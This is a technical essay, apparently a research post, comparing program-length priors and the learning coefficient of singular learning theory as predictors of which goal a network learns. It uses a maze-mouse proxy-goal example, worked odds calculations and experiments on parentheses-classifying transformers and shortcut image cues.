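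This difference matters for goals because, near a solution that sends the mouse to the corner, some weights may behave the same way in every training maze but differently once the cheese has moved. The volume behind λ includes those weights, while C(ε) excludes them. C(ε) is therefore specific to a goal in a way that λ is not, since it measures how much of weight space pursues that goal in new mazes as well as familiar ones. Bushnaq expects C(ε) to have its own counterpart of λ, at least as large as λ because matching on every input is a stricter condition. Bushnaq also suggests that the sampling methods used for the LLC might estimate this counterpart. It is not known how much larger than λ it would be in practice.

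Bushnaq also asks whether learning with networks and learning with programs are nearly interchangeable, as two programming languages are. One conjecture is that a learner using programs predicts about as well as a learner using networks, apart from an overhead for describing the architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, since a program with enough time and memory can simulate a network. The converse is that a network learner does about as well as a program learner, apart from an overhead for building a universal machine out of weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since some, such as a family of polynomials, can't simulate a general-purpose computer.

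The converse might still hold for architectures that can, such as recurrent networks or transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq tried to prove it for transformers but had trouble with the unused weights. Spare bits at the end of a program never affect the computation, but it is hard to build a network whose spare weights can take any value without disturbing the rest. As a result, unwanted multiplying factors kept appearing in the attempted proofs. If such factors are unavoidable, each bit of program could require several bits of weight space, and the number might vary between rules. A goal with a slightly shorter program could then occupy a smaller share of weight space than one with a longer program.

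## Four predictions on which the measures differ

Both measures leave constants undetermined, so a single training result can seldom distinguish them. Their predictions differ more clearly on how the odds between two goals should change when an experimenter changes the data. These differences can be derived by comparing two idealised Bayesian learners. One starts from the program-length prior, 2^(−K), over rules. The other starts from a smooth prior over a network's weights, so its preferences are governed by the learning coefficient λ. For two competing solutions, ΔK is the gap in program length in bits, Δλ the gap in learning coefficient, and δL the gap in average loss per example.

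A real experiment counts how many independent training runs end at each goal. The predictions apply to those counts only if SGD reaches the two solutions in roughly the proportions that one of the idealised learners assigns them. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) makes this assumption for the posterior over weights and calls it a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

### Equal fit and more data

If two goals fit every training example equally well, the program-length learner's odds stay at 2^ΔK as more data of the same kind is added. For the 10-bit gap used earlier, that is 1,024 to 1. The network learner's odds grow as n^Δλ, because the free energy of each solution contains the term λ ln n. With Δλ = 2, the odds are 10⁴ to 1 at n = 100 and 10⁸ to 1 at n = 10,000.

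Specifying a program takes K bits however much data there is, but weights need more precision as the data accumulate. Bushnaq notes in *From SLT to AIT* that with a tolerance of 1/n, the number of bits needed to specify the weights grows as λ log₂ n. A difference of Δλ = 2 therefore amounts to about 13 bits at n = 100 and 27 bits at n = 10,000.

Changing the programming language can't remove this difference. A new language might turn a 10-bit advantage into a 5-bit disadvantage, which would change the odds from 1,024 to 1 in favour to 32 to 1 against, but the odds still wouldn't vary with n. A new prior over weights likewise changes the level of the odds but not the exponent Δλ, as long as it assigns some probability to the neighbourhood of both solutions. How fast the odds change with n is therefore a much stronger test than which goal is more probable at any one n.

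The test needs two goals that start with nearly even odds, because 100 training runs would usually all learn the same goal whether the odds were 1,024 to 1 or 10⁸ to 1. If the odds are even at n = 100 and Δλ is 1/2, they reach 10 to 1 at n = 10,000, and the expected number of runs that learn the favored goal rises from 50 to 91 out of 100.

A small difference in fit could produce the same result. Suppose the odds change a hundredfold between n = 1,000 and n = 100,000. A Δλ of 1 would cause that change, but so would a loss gap of about 0.00005 per example, which is easy to overlook. Measuring at n = 10,000 would distinguish the two explanations, because by then a Δλ of 1 would have changed the odds tenfold and the loss gap only about 1.5 times.

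The prediction of flat odds also assumes that neither rule changes as the data grow. A memorised table needs a longer program for every new example, so its odds fall under a program-length prior too. Proxy goals meet the assumption, since "go to the corner" is the same instruction after a million mazes as after ten.

Two solutions can also have the same λ but differ in the multiplicity m, which enters the free energy through a log log n term. If m differs by 1, the odds between them grow in proportion to ln n, so they only double between n = 100 and n = 10,000, which few experiments could distinguish from constant odds.

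### A simpler solution that fits slightly worse

Now suppose the simpler solution has a higher loss, by δL per example. Every example then multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(−δL). The natural logarithm of the odds is

ΔK ln 2 − n δL under a program-length prior, and

Δλ ln n − n δL under the learning coefficient.

Setting each to zero gives the crossover sample size, which is ΔK ln 2 / δL for program length. For the learning coefficient, it is the n that satisfies the equation given earlier, n / ln n = Δλ / δL. The table uses a gap of 60 bits in program length and a gap of 5 in λ.

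| Loss gap δL | Crossover with ΔK = 60 bits | Crossover with Δλ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 4,160 | about 4,170 |
| 0.001 | about 41,600 | about 54,500 |
| 0.0001 | about 416,000 | about 671,000 |

At a loss gap of 0.01 the two crossovers are nearly the same, so observing a switch there would support neither measure. Measuring crossovers at several loss gaps would help, but the predictions diverge slowly as the gap shrinks. When the loss gap shrinks a hundredfold, the crossover grows by a factor of 100 under program length and 161 under the learning coefficient. An experimenter would have to measure very small loss gaps accurately to use that difference.

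The odds before the crossover are more informative. Program length predicts that the odds favoring the simpler solution are highest at the start and only fall as n grows. The learning coefficient predicts that they rise until n = Δλ/δL and then fall. In the earlier example, where Δλ = 1, δL = 0.01, and preference switches at about 650 examples, the learning coefficient gives odds of 9 to 1 at n = 10 and 37 to 1 at n = 100. A program-length gap of 9.3 bits gives the same crossover, but odds of about 590 to 1 at n = 10 and 240 to 1 at n = 100. The learning-coefficient formula is a large-sample approximation, so its value at n = 10 is unreliable, but the rise continues up to n = 100.

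The two measures also give similar limits on how badly a preferred solution can fit. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* describes "siren minima", where a wrong solution has more posterior weight than the right one because its λ is lower. Since λ cannot be negative, this is impossible once the wrong solution's excess loss exceeds λ ln n / n, where λ is the right solution's learning coefficient. For λ = 5 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.0046. Under a program-length prior, if the right rule has a 60-bit program, the limit is 60 ln 2 / n, or 0.0042. The paper suggests that siren minima help explain why gradient descent often gets stuck when used to find programs, but a bias towards short programs should produce similar traps.

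For agents such as the mouse, the crossover equation has a counterpart in reinforcement learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) proved a free energy formula in which regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, replaces loss, and n counts the agent's recorded attempts at the task. The attempts can come from different versions of the agent, which partly answers the objection that an agent's own behaviour changes its data. The proof covers, for example, deterministic environments in which the network can represent an optimal policy. For the formula to apply to a solution with more regret than the best one, the variance of the regret estimates must also meet a condition, which an experimenter would have to check separately for a slightly wrong proxy goal.

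### Changing examples that both rules label alike

A training set can contain many kinds of example on which two rules agree. Making one kind more common doesn't help either rule fit better or change the length of either program, so a program-length learner's odds of learning one rule rather than the other should not change.

Adding examples on which solutions A and B agree can change the network learner's odds, because λ depends on the data distribution. Take a network with two weights between −1 and 1. Near A, the loss is w₁² on ordinary examples and w₂² on the added ones. Near B, it is w₁² on both kinds. Without the added examples, w₂ doesn't affect the loss near either solution, so λ is 1/2 for both. Adding them raises λ to 1 for A and leaves it at 1/2 for B, so B's odds begin to grow as the square root of n. At n = 10,000, that is a factor of 100.

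Making existing examples more or less common doesn't change the LLC of a solution that fits perfectly, so Wang and Murfet's claim that changing the data distribution changes the LLC at each minimum is too strong. If no example's share changes by more than a factor of 10, neither does the loss at any nearby weight setting. The new low-loss region for tolerance ε then lies between the old regions for ε/10 and 10ε, so the exponent λ stays the same. Murfet and Troiani use the same fact when they replace one loss function with a more convenient one.

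Reweighting can still shift the odds and the estimated LLC at a realistic sample size. Suppose special examples make up 0.01% of the distribution and n is 1,000. Most training sets then contain none, so w₂ is almost free and the estimate for A is about 1/2. If the share rises to 10%, about 100 special examples confine w₂ to a narrow range, the estimate for A rises to about 1, and the odds shift roughly tenfold towards B. The exact λ of A is 1 in both cases, but when special examples are rare, a sample of 1,000 is too small for the estimate to reflect it.

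Rough estimates of λ in *Geometry of Program Synthesis* also varied with the data while the rule stayed the same. The task was again to find an A in a string of As and Bs. The estimates were 8.1 and 6.5 at two sampling temperatures for strings of up to 7 letters, and 3.2 and 3.4 for strings of up to 10. The decline was uneven and the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 3.5, so these figures illustrate the dependence on data but don't measure it well.

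Reweighting is a strong test of program length, which predicts no shift whichever language is chosen. It is a weaker test of the learning coefficient, which allows for a shift but doesn't by itself predict one. To get a prediction from the learning coefficient, an experimenter has to estimate both LLCs on the altered data before retraining, as Wang and Murfet did with two rules for classifying parentheses. Even then, a shift in the predicted direction might occur because the extra examples produce larger gradients towards one rule and so speed up its learning, whatever the final geometry.

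### One rule in two implementations

Two networks that compute the same rule have the same K but can have different learning coefficients. A model with one weight shows this. Let f(x) = w²(1 − w)x, and let the correct answer be 0 for every x. Both w = 0 and w = 1 compute the correct rule. The squared error is proportional to w⁴(1 − w)², which behaves like w⁴ near 0 and like (1 − w)² near 1. So λ is 1/4 at w = 0 and 1/2 at w = 1. Apart from a constant factor, the odds in favour of w = 0 are about 3 to 1 at n = 100 and 10 to 1 at n = 10,000.

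There is less evidence from actual programs. Murfet and Troiani compared their machine for finding an A with a second one, which an earlier search had found by random sampling and which keeps moving left after accepting. They allowed only one kind of misreading in each machine, in the instruction to accept on seeing the first A, and λ was 1/2 for both. The comparison does not show whether the coefficients differ when other misreadings are allowed.

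*Geometry of Program Synthesis* proves an upper bound on the learning coefficient λ that explains why a shorter machine can have a larger λ. It measures a machine's length as the number of states it uses times the number of symbols it uses. For machines with at most 2 states and 3 symbols, λ is at most 2.5 times that length, so a machine that uses all of them has a length of 6 and an upper bound of 15. In the task of finding an A, counting the directions in which the solution can vary reduces the upper bound to 8, and all but one of the estimates were smaller still. A shorter program therefore has a smaller upper bound, but λ itself also depends on how the machine uses its states and symbols. For example, a rule with an upper bound of 10 could have a λ of 9, while a longer rule with an upper bound of 15 has a λ of 7.

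A defender of the program-length account could accept all of this, because a theory about which goal a network learns need not predict how the network implements it. This contrast is therefore a weak test between the two accounts of goals. The experimenter would also have to examine the network's internals to tell the implementations apart, because they produce the same behaviour.

A goal can have several implementations, which affects how to measure its λ. The posterior weight of a goal is the sum of the weights of all its implementations, and with enough data the most degenerate one, which has the lowest λ, dominates. Suppose the corner goal has implementations with coefficients of 12 and 10, and the cheese goal has one with a coefficient of 11. An experimenter who measured only the first corner implementation would predict that the posterior favours cheese. With enough data it would favour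 the corner, because the corner's other implementation has λ = 10. That implementation outweighs the one with λ = 12 by about 10⁸ to 1 at n = 10,000.

### When both biases act together

One network could be biased toward both low learning coefficients and short descriptions. A prior over weights can give more probability to regions that compute rules with short programs. This would add a constant term to the free energy, while the λ ln n term grows with n. Elliott and colleagues note that the prior enters only through constant terms and that these can matter at small n, though their analysis leaves them out. In deriving the crossover equation, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues likewise assume that the smaller terms cancel.

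Suppose one goal is 10 bits shorter and the other has a λ lower by 1, and both fit equally well. If the prior rewards program length in full and nothing else contributes to the constant, the odds in favour of the shorter goal are

2^10 / n.

The shorter goal is favored by about 10 to 1 at n = 100. The preference switches at n = 1,024, and the more degenerate goal is favored by about 10 to 1 at n = 10,000. An experimenter who used only small training sets would conclude that program length decides the goal, or that degeneracy does if the sets were all large. Testing a range of training-set sizes would reveal both biases.

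In general the switch comes at n = 2^(ΔK/Δλ), so small changes in either gap can shift it greatly. With ΔK still at 10 bits, it comes at n = 32 if Δλ is 2, and at about a million if Δλ is 1/2. With ΔK = 30 bits and Δλ = 1, it comes at about a billion examples. A bias towards degenerate solutions could therefore exist but never change the outcome at sample sizes that are feasible in an experiment.

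The constant term also contains contributions unrelated to program length, including the constant c in the volume law that defines λ. If these are uncertain by 10 bits in either direction, a predicted switch at n = 1,024 could come anywhere between n = 1 and about a million. A constant advantage for one goal is therefore poor evidence for a program-length prior. It would be better evidence if, across many pairs of rules, the constant advantage grew by about one bit for each additional bit of ΔK.

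Elliott and colleagues point out that when the solutions differ in loss, a constant term can remove a switch. In the earlier case with Δλ = 1 and δL = 0.01, the simpler solution's largest lead was 37 to 1, or 5.2 bits. If the prior favours the more accurate solution by 6 bits, the simpler solution never leads. If the prior favours the simpler solution by 5 bits, the switch moves from about 650 examples to about 1,040. A gap in λ may therefore exist even when no switch appears.

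### How a defender could explain a bad result

A defender of program length has the most freedom in choosing the language and the knowledge a learner starts with. Either choice can change ΔK enough to reverse a prediction about which goal wins or to move a crossover. But if the odds between two fixed, equally accurate rules grew steadily with n, or shifted when examples on which both rules agree were reweighted, neither choice could explain the result, and the defender would have to abandon the fixed prior.

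A defender of description length could instead let the penalty on length grow with the data. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* contains a version of this idea, in which a Turing machine's free energy penalty is at most a constant times its length times ln n. Crossovers would then follow n / ln n, as they do for the learning coefficient. But that penalty measures the code length of the weights in a noisy program, so adopting it means accepting most of the rival theory. The defender could also measure a rule's length given the training data, so that changing the data changes the length. That could accommodate a shift after reweighting, but it would predict one only if the defender had specified in advance how the data shorten the description.

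The learning coefficient λ depends on the network's architecture, as K depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders of λ have less freedom in an experiment, however, because the network under study determines the architecture, while nothing determines the programming language. In the discussion of *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one participant compared architectures to universal machines and conjectured that λ might differ between architectures by only a bounded amount, as the invariance theorem shows for K between machines. Skalse replied that such a bound could be trivial, because λ already has a minimum and a maximum within each architecture.

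Defenders have more freedom in choosing what n means. It could be the number of distinct training examples or the number of examples processed so far, which differ when a network trains on the same data many times. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues suggest that SGD after t steps may behave like a posterior for some n that increases with t, but they don't specify how fast. Elliott and colleagues count the attempts in all the batches so far, which gives n a definite value in their setting. If a defender may choose the relation between n and t after seeing the results, almost any gradual change during training can fit a power of n.

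A defender of the learning coefficient could also blame a failed prediction on the estimates of λ, which depend on sampling settings and can be badly wrong in large networks, or on the constants, which can put the switch at a training set size larger than any tested. Neither explanation works well if the estimated gap is large and stable across settings and the odds still do not change. With Δλ = 1, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples should change the odds a hundredfold whatever the constants are, provided the formula is accurate at those sizes. Constant odds over that range would be about as strong evidence against the learning coefficient as steady growth would be against program length.

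Defenders of either measure can also attribute a failed prediction to SGD. A run may stay in the first solution it reaches, even if a Bayesian learner would have moved on. Both theories could then be correct about their own idealised learner and wrong about the network. A defender who makes this argument after a bad result gives up the claim that the measure predicts which goal training produces. Sampling from the posterior of the same small network would help locate the failure. If the samples follow n^Δλ but the SGD runs don't, the error is in treating SGD as a Bayesian learner. If the samples don't follow it either, the formula or the estimate of λ is wrong.

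## Choosing between two rules for parentheses

Wang and Murfet ran a version of the reweighting test on small transformers. The networks classified strings of parentheses, and two rules fitted every training string. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had already trained 270 networks on this task and found that the outcome varied from run to run.

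### Two rules that agree in training

Each string has an even number of symbols, at most 40, and the network labels it true or false. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The nested rule also requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones as the string is read from left to right. Under both rules, "(())" is true and "()((" is false, but "())(" is true only under the equal-count rule.

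Li and colleagues used a training set of 200,000 strings, half of which satisfy both rules and half neither. They left out every string like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but isn't correctly nested, so a network can get every training label right with either rule. A separate test on 1,000 of the left-out strings shows which rule the network learned. Accuracy on this test is the share of strings rejected, so a network that uses the equal-count rule scores 0 and one that uses the nesting rule scores 1.

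As a program, equal count keeps a running height and checks it at the end:

```
height = 0
for symbol in string:
    height += 1 if symbol == "(" else -1
return height == 0
```

The nested rule needs one more line inside the loop:

```
    if height < 0: return False
```

A program-length prior over Python programs therefore favours equal count, but a prior over programs in another language can favour nesting instead. For example, a language's only instruction might be to delete a chosen pair of symbols wherever it occurs. In that language, deleting "()" until nothing changes leaves an empty string if and only if the parentheses were correctly nested. Testing for equal count takes a second instruction, to also delete ")(".

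### What 270 networks learned

Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions), and weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. They trained each combination with five random initialisations and three orderings of the data, which gave 90 networks of each depth. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind used in training.

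| Layers | Accepted every left-out string | Rejected at least 90% of them | Judged them by the first symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 13 | 0 |

Li and colleagues conclude that networks fall into distinct clusters, each following a rule. That describes the one-layer networks well, but 147 of the 180 deeper ones fall between the two extremes in the table, and only three networks rejected every left-out string. Networks also took longer to settle on the nested rule, often doing so long after they had mastered the training strings.

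The 18 networks in the last column accepted a left-out string if it began with "(" and rejected it if it began with ")". They can't have relied on the first symbol alone in training, because that would mislabel half of the false strings. Li and colleagues suggest that this behavior is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it on strings they were trained on. But a network that requires both equal counts and a first symbol of "(" would also label every training string correctly, and it would treat the left-out strings the same way these 18 did. At least three rules therefore fit the training data, and the third scores about 0.55 on the test because about 55% of the left-out strings begin with ")".

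Depth had the largest effect on which rule a network learned. A single layer of attention can compare the total numbers of openings and closings, but checking nesting requires computing the height at each position and then checking whether any height is negative, which is easier with a second layer. Weight decay pushed one-layer and three-layer networks towards equal count, but two-layer networks towards the nested rule. The number of heads had no significant effect. With these settings fixed, changing only the initialisation or the data order could move a network's score by more than 90 percentage points.

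The difference between two-layer and three-layer models is hard to explain by program length, because both depths can learn either rule and the rules don't change. A defender could reply that each architecture acts as its own programming language. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which read a string one symbol at a time as the Python programs do, and all scored above 0.6. An experiment has to keep the architecture fixed and change only the data to rule out the defender's reply.

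### Susceptibilities

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), when two weight settings have the same training loss, researchers observe which of their extrapolations gradient descent selects rather than predict it in advance. Wang and Murfet tried to predict and control this selection with susceptibility, a quantity borrowed from physics. A material's susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation changes when a weak magnetic field is applied. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined a counterpart for networks, with the posterior over weights in place of the material and a small change in the training data in place of the field.

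Let φ(w) be any quantity that depends on the weights, and ⟨φ⟩ its posterior average. Now move a small share h of the data distribution onto a single example x. The susceptibility of φ to x is

χₓ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L).

Here ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and β has the same role as in the LLC estimator. The second expression is a covariance over the original posterior, so one set of sampled weights is enough to estimate the effect of every training example without retraining. Upweighting x shifts the posterior away from weights that do badly on x, so the average of φ falls if φ tends to be high at those weights and rises if it tends to be low there.

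For the parentheses, φ is the rise in loss near one trained solution, and its average multiplied by nβ is the estimated LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore interpret a positive χₓ as a sign that more copies of x would raise that solution's LLC. To favour the nested rule, they look for strings with a high susceptibility at equal-count networks and a low one at nested networks. *Susceptibilities and Patterning* (Elliott and Murfet, 2026) gives the general method, which inverts the whole table of susceptibilities to find the data change that produces a chosen effect. Taking the difference between two susceptibilities approximates this method.

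The interpretation in terms of the LLC is also approximate, because φ is still computed from the loss on the original data. For example, if a model has one weight, an average loss of w², and an added example with loss 4w², the new average loss is (1 + 3h)w². The posterior tightens, so nβ times the average of the original loss drops from 1/2 to 0.5/(1 + 3h), and the susceptibility is negative. But the LLC on the new data is computed from the new loss, so it stays at 1/2. Susceptibilities can therefore help researchers choose which strings to try, but measuring the change in the LLC requires a new estimate on the altered data. Wang and Murfet made those estimates too.

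### Almost nested and almost equal strings

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities for 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' networks. They then compared the three networks that scored highest on the test (0.911 to 0.915) with the three that scored lowest (0 to 0.111), and examined the strings where the two groups differed most.

Most of the strings with a higher susceptibility at the nested networks were nested strings with two extra closing parentheses at the end, such as "(())))". Wang and Murfet call these almost nested. Their height goes below zero only in the last two positions, so a nesting check has few violations to detect.

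At the other extreme, the clearest pattern was in false strings that Wang and Murfet call almost equal, whose counts differ by two, the smallest possible imbalance in a string of even length. They also required the strings they generated to have spent at least as many steps below zero as above it at every point, as in "))()". A nesting check can detect many violations in such strings, even though the counts are nearly balanced. Some true strings had slightly more extreme susceptibilities, but Wang and Murfet set them aside because they showed no clear pattern. They therefore based the added data on a human description of the measurements rather than on the formula itself.

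For the almost-nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the original false strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost-nested strings. For the almost-equal dataset, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost-equal strings. Both rules still labelled every string correctly, and neither dataset contained any left-out strings. Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 existing three-layer networks on each dataset and trained 100 new networks per dataset, using 10 initialisations and 10 data orders.

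| Training data | LLC of equal-count networks | LLC of nested networks | Mean score of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | hardly changed | rose substantially | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | fell | fell much more | 0.497 |

On the original data, most new networks followed the equal-count rule and some followed the nested rule. With almost-nested strings added, all 100 followed the equal-count rule. With almost-equal strings added, the scores shifted toward the nested rule.

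A fixed program-length prior predicts the same outcome on all three datasets. The outcomes differed, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If each run had even a 10% probability of learning the nested rule, none of 100 independent runs would learn it in only about one in 38,000 experiments. The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is weaker evidence. It is at least 2.7 standard errors if the runs are independent, but the 100 runs share only 10 initialisations.

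The last defense of the program-length account is that the two types of network may not have fit the data equally well. The best "nested" networks in the comparison scored about 0.91, so they only approximate the rule and could fail on almost-nested strings. If such a network wrongly accepted one in a thousand of the 18,300 new strings with 99% confidence, its total loss would rise by about 84 nats, enough to cancel a 120-bit (83-nat) advantage in program length. Wang and Murfet treat both solutions as having zero training loss. Measuring the loss of each type of network separately on the added strings would show whether that approximation is close enough.

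### Did the learning coefficient cause the shift?

In both experiments, the gap between the estimated LLCs moved in the direction that the outcomes later followed. In one of them, Wang and Murfet had chosen almost-equal strings to raise the LLC of equal-count networks, but it fell. The gap moved in favor of the nested rule only because the LLC of nested networks fell further. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a method that assumes infinitesimal changes.

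The one-weight example shows how large such an error can be. The susceptibility predicts that nβ times the average original loss falls by 1.5h. If the added example makes up 18% of the data, about the share of the almost-nested strings, the predicted value is 0.23 and the true value is 0.32. At 36%, about the share of the almost-equal strings, the predicted value is −0.04 and the true value is 0.24. The negative prediction is impossible because the loss is measured from its minimum. The susceptibility gives the right direction of change in this example, but it may not in a network with many interacting weights.

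Wang and Murfet did not predict the size of the effect, which would be a stricter test than its direction. With 200,000 distinct training strings, a change of 1 in the LLC gap should multiply the odds between the rules by 200,000. If we treat the mean scores as the shares of nested networks, the almost-equal data multiplied the odds by only about 2.2, which corresponds to a change of 0.065 in the gap. If the measured change were much larger than 0.065, it would mean that SGD responds far more weakly than the posterior should, or that the estimates are on the wrong scale.

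Reweighting doesn't change the exact learning coefficient of a perfect solution, so the measured changes must come from sampling at a finite precision. About 0.25% of the original training strings were almost nested. Misjudging all of them, at a loss of 4 each, would raise the average loss by 0.01. With nβ set to 100, as Wang and Murfet had it, that makes a weight setting only about 2.7 times less probable in the sampling. A posterior based on all 200,000 strings would make it e^2000 times less probable. The estimated LLC on the original data may therefore be low partly because the sampling includes weight settings whose mistakes the full training set would rule out.

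The posterior could still respond to the new proportions. Almost-nested strings became roughly 70 times as common. For each weight that only these strings constrain near a nested solution, the odds would shift towards the equal-count rule by a factor of about √70, or 8. Two or three such weights could account for a large change in outcomes, but nobody has counted how many there are.

A simpler explanation is that the added strings changed how well a network can do by looking at the first symbol alone. Every almost-equal string begins with ")", because one that began with "(" would have spent more steps above zero than below after its first symbol. Almost-nested strings begin with "(", apart from the trivial string "))". Based on the dataset sizes, using only the first symbol labels 75% of the original training strings correctly, about 66% of the almost-nested dataset and about 92% of the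 almost-equal one. The mean scores of the new networks are in the same order.

A network trained on almost-equal data could learn the first-symbol shortcut early and add a count later. It would fit the training strings perfectly and score about 0.55. Many such networks could therefore produce a mean of 0.497 even if none had learned to check nesting. Li and colleagues found no deeper network that had settled on the first symbol, but they trained their networks on data where the shortcut worked less well. Wang and Murfet do not report checking for it. An experimenter could check by separating the left-out strings by first symbol, since a network that checks nesting would reject both groups and one that uses the shortcut would reject only the strings that begin with ")". Swapping opening and closing parentheses in half of the almost-equal strings would also remove the cue while leaving the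 imbalance at two.

Even without a shortcut, the added strings could act through gradients. A half-trained network makes more mistakes on hard examples, so these examples have more influence on its next updates. A network with only a partial nesting check makes many mistakes on almost-nested strings, and correcting them may push it to count before a complete check has formed. This account also fits evidence that networks don't always settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree (2024)* describes transformers learning to form English questions from data that fit two grammatical rules. Training loss was stable in every run, but in some runs behaviour on unfamiliar sentences kept oscillating between the rules. The rule such a network follows at the last training step is weak evidence of a lasting preference.

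If shortcuts or gradients explain the result, it still counts against a fixed prior over programs, provided the fit was equal. This is because the shortcut rule also fits all three datasets and its program doesn't change either. But the result would then give the learning coefficient no particular support. A control could separate the explanations by adding strings that are just as hard for a half-trained network but leave the LLC gap unchanged.

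Later work on the method does not settle the matter, because it targeted losses on a benchmark rather than LLCs. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers. The original model favoured long answers. After retraining, its accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on test cases where the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted. So susceptibilities can find influential examples in a much larger network.

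The original parentheses networks could provide a further test without new data. Most three-layer networks that Wang and Murfet trained on the original strings learned equal count, so that rule should have the lower LLC there. They plot the estimates for 15 networks, but their argument relies on how the estimates change between datasets, and they do not state which rule has the lower LLC on the original data. Li and colleagues found that, with weight decay, two-layer networks moved towards the nested rule and three-layer networks towards equal count. If the learning coefficient explains the choice, the order of the two LLCs should reverse between those depths.

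## Tests of description length with competing cues, grammars and formal languages

In the parentheses experiments, nobody measured the length of either rule. Other researchers have measured the complexity of each competing solution and then checked which one a network learned. They usually call this measure a description length or Kolmogorov complexity, but it can be a parameter count, the size of a compressed string, a grammar's score or a network's learning speed. Some of these are closer to λ than to program length.

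### Image cues that fit equally well

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues came nearest to measuring both quantities in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They trained networks on pictures of a single shape against a black background, in which several cues each predicted the label perfectly. For example, every picture in one class might show a small red triangle, and every picture in another a large green square. A network could get every training label right by using colour, shape, scale or orientation. Test pictures then mixed the cues to reveal which one the network relied on. A network that classed a small green triangle with the large green squares would be relying on colour.

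A plain feedforward network, a ResNet20 and a vision transformer all relied on colour in runs from 10 random initialisations. The ResNet20 also made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale became the dominant cue.

Scimeca and colleagues estimated the Kolmogorov complexity of each cue by counting the parameters of the narrowest ResNet20 they found that could learn the cue's labels with less than 1% training error. They also examined the weights around solutions that used each cue. In one test, they perturbed the weights by increasing amounts, retrained the network for 50 epochs, and recorded how large the perturbation had to be before the network stopped using the original cue. They treated that distance as the size of the solution's basin of attraction.

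| Cue | Parameters in the smallest network that learned it | Rank in ResNet20's preference | Rank by basin size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The parameter counts match the order of preference exactly, while the basin results reverse scale and shape. This is not strong evidence for description length over geometry, because the two columns don't directly measure program length or the learning coefficient, λ. Parameter count is a poor proxy for program length, as the earlier point about loops shows. It also limits λ, which is at most half the number of parameters. In those narrow networks, λ is therefore at most 600 for colour, 2,300 for scale and 8,800 for shape, so the match with preference could equally be cited in support of the learning coefficient.

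The basin test doesn't explain why networks prefer colour, because a network that starts far from a colour solution and returns to colour is itself an example of that preference. Scimeca and colleagues also plotted the loss along random directions and found flatter, wider valleys around colour solutions than around orientation solutions. But flatness at one scale doesn't determine λ. For example, the losses w² and 100w² both have a λ of 1/2, although the second valley is ten times narrower.

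A third test followed a curve of nearly zero loss from a colour solution to an orientation solution. Networks along the curve used colour until close to the orientation end. This suggests colour solutions are more abundant, though a single curve samples very little of a high-dimensional space.

λ would probably have predicted the choice of colour over orientation, because every measurement points that way. Scale and shape are the interesting pair. LLC estimates for those two solutions, on ambiguous pictures without the colour cue, would show whether λ also favours scale or, like the basins, favours shape. If it favoured shape, it would have failed on a choice that the parameter count got right.

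### Random weights and Boolean functions

Scimeca and colleagues attribute their results to the abundance of simple functions in weight space. They cite the bound P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b), which, like the inequality discussed earlier, holds in only one direction. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard et al., 2025) examines a case small enough to sample.

Mingard and colleagues used networks that take seven binary inputs and return one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a string of 128 bits completely describes the function a network computes. They measured the string's complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, which gives low values to strings that repeat earlier patterns. They drew 100 million random weight settings to see how often each function appeared, then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations, stopping when training error first reached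 zero. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set.

The experiment also varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions, which earlier studies could rarely do. In networks with tanh activations, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens this bias. With a standard deviation of 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, networks typically learned functions more complex than the target and generalised much worse when the target was simple.

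This happens because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, while the probability of each function falls exponentially with K. At the narrow setting, the two rates are about the same, so every level of complexity gets a similar total probability. At the wide setting, the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumber them by an even larger factor.

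Mingard and colleagues combined the measured prior with the fit to the training data and predicted the complexity of the functions that SGD found. The predictions captured the main trends for several targets and training-set sizes. (Some of the same researchers had earlier compared SGD with Bayesian sampling directly.)

Neither a fixed program-length prior nor the learning coefficient λ can explain the effect of the initial weights. Widening the distribution of those weights doesn't change the shortest program for any function, and switching to a different smooth prior over weights doesn't change λ.

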